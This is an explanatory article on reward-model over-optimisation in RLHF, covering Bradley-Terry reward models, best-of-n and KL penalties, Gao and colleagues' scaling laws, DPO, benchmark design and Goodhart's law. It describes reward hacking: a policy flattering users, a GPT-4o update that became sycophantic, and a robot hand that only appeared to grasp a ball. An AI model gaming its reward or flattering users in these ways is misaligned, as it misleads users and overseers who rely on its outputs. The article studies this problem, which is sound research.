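# Reward-model over-optimisation and which preference dimensions a learned reward encodes

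## From human comparisons to a training score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily specify, such as helpfulness or a good tone. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from those choices to give any answer a single score, which predicts how much people would prefer it. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. Because the score is a stand-in for the quality people care about, training the policy too hard to raise it can make the answers worse even as their scores rise, which researchers call over-optimisation. Whether a higher score means a better answer therefore depends on which properties of an answer affect the score, and how strongly.

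### One comparison

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice, and the policy writes two answers. Answer A, about 50 words long, says yes and advises cooling the rice quickly, freezing it in portions and reheating it until it steams. Answer B, about 200 words long, compliments the user on a thoughtful question, gives its advice as a list, and wrongly adds that the rice can stand on the counter overnight first. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice become one row in the dataset.

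Developers could instead ask the annotator to write an ideal answer, and they usually collect some of these first, for a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that tone, politeness or creativity rarely have one correct form to imitate.

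Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the network turns the prompt and answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

To connect scores with choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

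P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

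loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. The formula then puts the chance that a person prefers A at 35%, and the loss is 1.04. Training adjusts the network's weights so that A's score rises and B's falls. When the scores reach 1.5 and 0.3, the predicted chance is 77% and the loss is 0.26. The push on the score difference equals one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, so it has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.23. Pairs therefore have less influence on training as the reward model gets better at predicting them.

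A reward model never fits human comparisons perfectly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements of counselling replies. It was about 78% accurate on test pairs.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to both scores in the rice example gives 101.5 and 100.3. The difference is still 1.2, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. If a reward model added 5 points to every answer about food and 20 to every answer about poetry, no comparison between two answers to the same prompt would reveal it. Liu and colleagues note that only differences in score are identifiable from pairwise data. A score of 4.0 for a poem and 1.5 for advice about rice therefore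 doesn't mean that the poem is the better answer, and averages of raw scores across prompts need some care.

This arbitrary offset is mostly harmless, because the usual ways of using the score also compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons can also leave a feature's weight undetermined, which is less harmless. With the simple scoring layer above, fitting a reward model amounts to logistic regression on the *differences* between two answers' features. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the difference in politeness is always zero, and the data provide no information about how much weight politeness should have.

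### One number, many dimensions

Here, a dimension is a property on which answers differ and which may affect preference, such as correctness, length or agreement with the user. The two rice answers differ on at least four dimensions (correctness, length, flattery and the use of a list), and the annotator made one choice between them without recording the reasons for it.

Two very different reward models can fit this comparison equally well. Suppose the first adds 1.8 points for a correct answer and 0.4 points for every hundred words. A gains 1.8 for being correct and loses 0.6 for being 150 words shorter, so it leads B by 1.2. Suppose the second ignores correctness and deducts 0.8 points for every hundred words. A again leads by 1.2, so both models assign the same probability to the annotator's choice. They would disagree if the lengths were swapped, so that the correct answer had 200 words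 and the wrong one 50. The first model would then put the correct answer 2.4 points ahead, while the second would put it 1.2 points behind.

The replies in real pairs also differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, which was longer, more cautious and more up to date. A reward model could learn from this comparison to favour accuracy, caution, length, or some mixture.

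More pairs help, provided the dimensions do not always move together, but nobody sets the weights by hand. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers a software agent that has to choose a plan for cleaning up after it has caused harm. It notes that human judges and a language model may weight the same written criteria differently from one scenario to the next. A reward model that learns from the human choices picks up those weightings implicitly. The method is attractive because people can express trade-offs that they could not write down, but for the same reason someone has to work out afterwards what the score contains.

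### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use of the reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Developers can add this method to almost any model, but they must generate n answers for every one they show.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that it generates high-scoring answers. Suppose the policy generates four answers to the rice question, and they score 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3. Subtracting the mean, 0.6, from each score gives the answers' *advantages*, which are 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. The training update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works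 this way, and Baldo and colleagues used it with groups of 16. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation, uses an extra network to estimate the baseline instead of taking the group mean. The prompt-only offset cancels in GRPO too, since it shifts every score in the group and the mean by the same amount.

Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the kind of text the reward model learned to judge. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for distance, and train the policy to maximise

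average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. It is computed by drawing many answers from the trained policy, dividing each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting one, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, in nats, is 0 for an unchanged policy and about 3 if every answer the policy gives is 20 times as probable as it was at the start.

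The constant τ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If answers A and B were equally likely at the start and A scores 1.2 points higher, then with τ = 0.5 the ideal policy writes A 11 times as often as B. With τ = 0.1 it writes A about 160,000 times as often. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in score is enough to make the policy choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even if the difference doesn't reflect anything people value.

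Best-of-n has no τ, but it moves the distribution as well, and by an amount one can work out. Line up all the answers the policy might give from the lowest score to the highest, and let u be an answer's position on that line, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws all have to fall below it. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winning draw, which gives

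KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Increasing n to 256 takes sixteen times as many samples but raises the distance only to 4.55 nats. The formula assumes that no answers tie, and it overstates the distance when they do. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent formula, so developers estimate its KL divergence from samples during training. With both methods on the same scale, developers can compare how much each gains or loses at a given distance.

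A KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy to raise its score, but it doesn't correct the score itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on a reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to validate nearly anything users wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, the new signal had outweighed the main rewards while the offline benchmarks still looked good.

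### Where preference reward models stand in 2026

In mathematics and programming, verifiable rewards have largely replaced learned scores. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and the result is the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages: the program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game as long as passing the check means achieving the goal. Baldo and colleagues say such rewards are now standard and allow much longer optimisation than preference models do. Developers can also relax other safeguards. Lambert observes that they often dropped the KL penalty altogether when training reasoning models this way.

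Most requests come with nothing to check a response against. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the lack of a reward as the basic difficulty in applying reinforcement learning to language models, and conclude that developers have to build a reward from human data. Even where a check exists, it may cover little of what people want. A test suite can show that code runs, but not that the accompanying explanation is clear.

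For open-ended work, the main alternative is the rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model judges the answer against each criterion, and the training system combines the verdicts into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. For the rice question, one criterion might be whether the answer says to cool the rice quickly, and another might be whether it contains unsafe advice. One advantage of a rubric is that the weights are visible. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they argue that preference models can still encode properties that are hard to list.

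Developers differ in how far they have moved away from conventional scalar reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek went furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing them with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. The policy itself does the grading, with only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA kept more of the older approach. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its main reinforcement learning stage sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained a specialist chat model, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and used it as one of several teachers for the final model.

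Rubrics and learned preferences are less distinct than the labels suggest. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preference data to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the one that applies them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA system whose generative reward model learned partly from human votes between chatbot answers. Changing the form of the reward model does not separate the preferences tangled together in the rice example if the training signal is still only a choice between two answers.

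### The path of a single dimension

A preference dimension such as flattery can be lost or change weight at any of four stages between the annotators and the finished policy. It is *measurable* if the paired answers in the dataset differ in flattery, so that annotators' choices could reveal a preference about it. It is *expressed* if that difference predicts which answer annotators chose. It is *encoded* if changing only the flattery in an answer changes the reward model's score. It is *intact under optimisation* if the score still gives flattery the right sign and roughly the right weight on answers written by a policy trained to raise that score.

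## How over-optimisation is measured

The reward model's score can rise while the answers get worse, so researchers need a second measure of quality that is not used in training. They record both as the policy moves away from its starting point and look for the point where the second measure begins to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

### What counts as over-optimisation

The *proxy reward* is the learned score that training raises, and the *true reward* is the quality that score stands for. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose training raises the proxy reward from 0 to 2 and the true reward from 0 to 1. This isn't yet over-optimisation, because the answers improved, although by less than the proxy reward indicates. If more training raises the proxy reward to 3 but lowers the true reward to 0.7, that second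 stretch is over-optimisation, even though the policy is still better than at the start. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this strict definition. Other researchers also use the term for the gap between the two rewards, which can appear well before the true reward falls.

Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation. A reward model overfits when it predicts its training pairs well but does badly on new pairs from the same source. Developers can detect this with held-out pairs before they train any policy. A reward model that does well on the held-out pairs can still fail later, when a policy writes answers unlike any in the training or held-out pairs.

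In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found over-optimisation even with noise-free labels. Noisy labels therefore aren't the explanation either, although they do make reward models worse.

Reward hacking is closer in meaning to over-optimisation, but it refers to a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without improving the answer, such as the compliment in the rice example, while over-optimisation describes the average result over many answers. A policy can learn to flatter while also becoming more accurate, so its average true reward may still go up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats over-optimisation as the combined result of many such exploits.

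### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the fall in quality with human judges is expensive because the differences are small. Each point on the curve needs many judgements, and fitting the curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model. Its score is the true reward by definition, and it can label as many answers as the experiment needs.

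The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held out 10% and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model.

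The gold model was deliberately larger than any of the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues made the scores comparable by shifting them so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaling the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

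### The two fitted laws

As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly further distance reduces the improvement.

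For best-of-n, the peak is easy to find. Multiplying out gives R = αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d = α/(2β),

and putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The best-of-n formula for KL divergence gives 4 nats when choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from only 16 gives a gold score of 0.90, and choosing from 60,000 lowers the score from its peak to 0.66. The curve returns to zero, the starting policy's score, at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt. With constants like these, a developer using best-of-n would lose some quality and waste a lot of computation long before doing worse than the starting policy.

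For reinforcement learning, the same steps put the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it occurs at a KL divergence of 20 nats. Reducing β by an eighth, to 0.35, moves it to 41 nats. A small error in estimating β could therefore lead a developer to stop training much too early or much too late. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues expect it to fail very close to the starting policy.

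"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula for gold scores using results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The gold scores followed the prediction. The paper found no equally good formula for the proxy scores.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, β fell smoothly as Gao and colleagues increased the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size. Such patterns let a developer estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with smaller ones.

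More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and a proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686 on held-out pairs. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

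Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tuned n separately for each proxy and recorded the peak gold score. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Such growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root, although the larger proxies did favour the square root.

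Aouad and colleagues also ran a test with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The slow growth persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The theory behind the law suggests letting the KL budget grow only about as fast as log M. However, they did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they had no human labels.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on only two sizes.

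A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, because it determined how far the policy moved along the gold-score curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse through over-optimisation. A policy can also increase its KL divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat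 higher peak gold score.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model. The fitted law implies that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

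### What a gold score can hide

A gold model only stands in for human judgement, and its scores can be wrong. In one published example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The apparent recovery in true reward on this prompt was an error in the gold model's scoring.

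Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of the gold model's isolated errors, but not its consistent ones. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be correlated. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, and the experiment will understate over-optimisation. The setup also leaves out mistakes by human judges. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. In such a case, a policy can satisfy the labels perfectly and still fail to do what people wanted.

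A second limitation, which matters more for tracing individual dimensions, is that the gold model gives only a total score. If the average gold score falls by 0.3 after the peak, lower correctness might have subtracted 0.5 while a clearer layout added 0.2, or every dimension might have declined slightly. The curve would look the same in both cases. Correctness could even start to fall before the peak if gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. A developer who stopped at the peak would then have the best total score but a policy that was already getting less accurate. Checking whether optimisation has degraded a dimension requires measuring that dimension separately.

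I think the shape of the curve is better supported than the exact numbers, because researchers have found the same shape with other judges and with quite different training methods.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It turns around the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, to get the reward that would make a particular policy ideal:

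r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Here π(y|x) is the policy's current probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is its probability at the start of training. The prompt-only term cancels as before, so developers can use the remaining term in the Bradley-Terry loss. If τ = 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as probable, its *implicit reward* is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30.

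Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation still occurs when the policy has no separate score to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit reward. They ran each method at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset, and they used the win rate in place of the gold score.

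Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With a weak KL constraint, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The policy had not yet seen most of the comparisons at that point, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline.

The law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about equally well, and that is the form of the best-of-n law. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to determine which formula is right.

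The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it, especially with IPO. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiments, but in direct alignment the same network acts as both policy and reward model, so making it larger also improves the implicit reward. The effect of model size here may therefore reflect the benefit of a larger reward model that Gao and colleagues had already found.

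Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, which DPO is known to exaggerate. The correction changed the balance between win rate and distance, but the over-optimisation continued and may have worsened, so length was evidently not its only cause.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

Running a full optimisation for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare them by accuracy, the share of benchmark pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well. But Rafailov and colleagues later found that, among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate.

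In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten conventional reward models by flipping different proportions of the training labels. They used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they measured the improvement a policy got from training on the proxy as a share of the improvement available from training on the gold model. Accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is clearly informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

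Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined what the benchmark pairs contribute to the problem. They tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward can be whether the final answer is correct. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao's best-of-n formula to the proxy and true rewards. Their measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve, so it is 0 when the curves coincide. Because γ counts any gap between the curves, it is broader than the strict definition of over-optimisation.

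Measuring γ took over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested 16 benchmark designs that need less compute to see which predicted it. For one of their two policies, the table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark score explains. In every row, a reward model gets credit only if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

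| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.94 |
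| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design of the mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and it predicts almost nothing. This is partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the wrong answers tended to be much longer. A reward model could do well by preferring short answers, without checking any mathematics.

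A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project seems to have done this. It scored 95.1% on the first design, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length, averaging 407 tokens. When choosing among 64 answers from the policy, it picked a correct one only 26.2% of the time. A Qwen reward model that grades solutions step by step scored lower on the first design, at 66.4%, but picked a correct answer more often, 52.8% of the time.

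These results come from 14 reward models, mostly on mathematics. In a smaller test of nine reward models on code and safety, varied answers also worked better than the existing benchmarks, though the safety results were unstable. Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a design only because it best predicts γ. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for performance after PPO, where another exceeded 0.83.

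Reinforcement learning needs a reward model to spread its scores apart as well as rank answers correctly. If a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, their order may be right, but their advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance makes this kind of training slow, and that a more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy less effectively. The variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

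*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind in PPO. These models had been trained on answers from a different policy, or on different prompts, than the ones used in PPO.

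## Why optimisation finds the dimensions a reward captures badly

Optimisation changes every dimension that affects the score, and changes those with the largest weights the most. If a reward model gives a dimension too much weight, the policy exaggerates it. An invented example with two dimensions can be solved exactly. Altering one part of the example at a time separates causes of over-optimisation that can look the same on a curve of total reward.

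### An example with two dimensions

Suppose answers differ only in correctness, z₁, and length, z₂. Among the starting policy's answers, both are independent standard normal variables. Each averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and long answers are just as likely to be correct as short ones. The true reward is

R = z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₂².

More correctness always helps. More length helps up to z₂ = 1, one standard deviation above the average, and then does harm. Two reward models weight the dimensions in opposite ways:

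reward model A: 0.2z₁ + 0.8z₂

reward model B: 0.8z₁ + 0.2z₂

The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(t × score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here t = 1/τ is the strength of optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls this exponential tilting.

Tilting a normal distribution shifts its average without changing its spread. A dimension with weight w starts with a density proportional to e^(−z²/2). Multiplying that by e^(twz) gives a density proportional to e^(−(z − tw)²/2), so the average moves from 0 to tw. Under A, average correctness therefore rises to 0.2t and average length to 0.8t. Under B, correctness rises to 0.8t and length to 0.2t.

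The average of z₂² is its variance plus its squared mean, and the variance doesn't change, so only the squared mean affects the gain in true reward:

A: 0.2t + 0.5(0.8t) − 0.25(0.8t)² = 0.6t − 0.16t²

B: 0.8t + 0.5(0.2t) − 0.25(0.2t)² = 0.9t − 0.01t²

The proxy reward rises by (0.2² + 0.8²)t = 0.68t in both cases. Shifting a standard normal by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats from the original, so the total KL divergence is also the same in both cases, at 0.34t².

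| Strength t | KL (nats) | Proxy gain, A and B | True gain, A | True gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 0.36 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 5.44 | 2.72 | −0.16 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 8.50 | 3.40 | −1.00 | 4.25 |

At t = 5, both policies have gained 3.4 points of proxy reward at a distance of 8.5 nats, so a developer who tracked only proxy reward and distance could not tell them apart. A's policy writes answers that are 4 standard deviations longer than before and only 1 standard deviation more correct, which lowers its true reward by 1.0. B's policy writes answers that are 1 standard deviation longer and 4 more correct, which raises its true reward by 4.25.

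A's true reward peaks at t = 1.875, or about 1.2 nats. Average length is best at t = 1.25, so the answers at the peak are half a standard deviation too long.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, A's true gain is d(1.03 − 0.47d). This has the form d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. Here, β comes entirely from the squared term in the true reward. The match shows that one overweighted dimension with diminishing returns is enough to produce such a curve, though it doesn't show that length caused the decline in their experiments.

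### Goodhart's law and its four types

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves beyond the range where the correlation held. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the proxy.

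Length can illustrate more than one kind of Goodhart failure. Gao and colleagues note that informative answers may tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A policy can then add words without adding information, which is causal Goodhart. If extra length helps within the training data but stops helping beyond it, the failure is extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their fitted laws might break down for models capable of it.

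### Noise slows the gains

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normal. Gao and colleagues derive the average true reward of answers with a given proxy score x̂:

E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Under the regressional formula, if an answer's quality X has a variance of 1 and the noise Z in its score has a variance of 0.5, the expected gain in quality is two-thirds of the gain in score. An answer that scores 3 points above average is therefore only 2 points better on average. The fraction shrinks as the noise grows, but it never reaches zero or turns negative, so a higher score always predicts a better answer.

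Tilting leads to the same conclusion. The factor e^(t(X + Z)) splits into e^(tX) × e^(tZ). Because Z is independent of X, the noise factor does not affect the distribution of X, so for a given t the true reward rises exactly as much as it would without noise. The noise only increases the KL divergence needed for that rise. At 8.5 nats, the policy gains 3.37 in true reward with this noise and 4.12 without it.

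Independent normal noise can therefore slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise wasn't independent and normal or another Goodhart mechanism was involved. They attributed the shortfall in α, the initial slope, to regressional Goodhart. Under their fitted law, retraining the reward model in rounds doesn't reduce that shortfall.

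Gans models a spurious feature, such as compliments, by writing the score as a weighted sum of true quality and that feature. The tilt towards quality then includes an extra factor that depends on how the feature varies with quality. If compliments are equally common in good and bad answers, this factor is constant and rewarding them has the same effect as noise. If they are more common in bad answers, rewarding them works against the reward for quality.

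### Wrong weights and changing relations

If we drop the squared term from the example, the true reward becomes z₁ + 0.5z₂, and more length always helps. A's policy then gains 0.6t and B's gains 0.9t, so A's policy keeps improving under optimisation even though its weights are badly wrong. A large enough weight with the wrong sign lowers the true reward from the start. For example, optimising a reward model that scored 0.2z₁ − 0.8z₂ would change the true reward by −0.2t. The true reward doesn't rise and then fall in either case.

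The rise and fall depends on the squared term. Suppose a third reward model scores answers as z₁ + 0.5z₂, the best linear fit to the original true reward among the starting answers. About 84% of those answers are shorter than the ideal length, so the harm from excessive length hardly shows in the data. Optimising this score gives a true gain of 1.25t − 0.0625t², which peaks at 62.5 nats. The changing relation between length and quality is therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, even with the best-fitting weights.

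The weight on length determines how soon the decline begins. A overweights length and peaks at 1.2 nats, while B underweights it and peaks at 688. At 8.5 nats, B's policy has gained more than the policy trained on the best-fitting weights (4.25 against 3.76), although B predicts the true reward of the starting answers slightly less well. The reward model that is most accurate on the starting data is therefore not always the best one to optimise.

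Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason their gold scores fell, and to account for most of the β term. If so, their larger reward models had a smaller β because they remained accurate further from the training data. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

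### Omitted dimensions

If the reward model in the example scored only length and gave correctness no weight, average correctness would stay at 0 however long training continued. An omitted dimension gets worse only if something, such as a correlation or a limited resource, connects it to the dimensions the score rewards.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a limited resource restricts how much of them all can exist at once. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

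They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives 7.07 to each of those and nothing to the others, for a total of 14.1. A system that started at 18, with a diverse feed and a healthy community, would end up worse.

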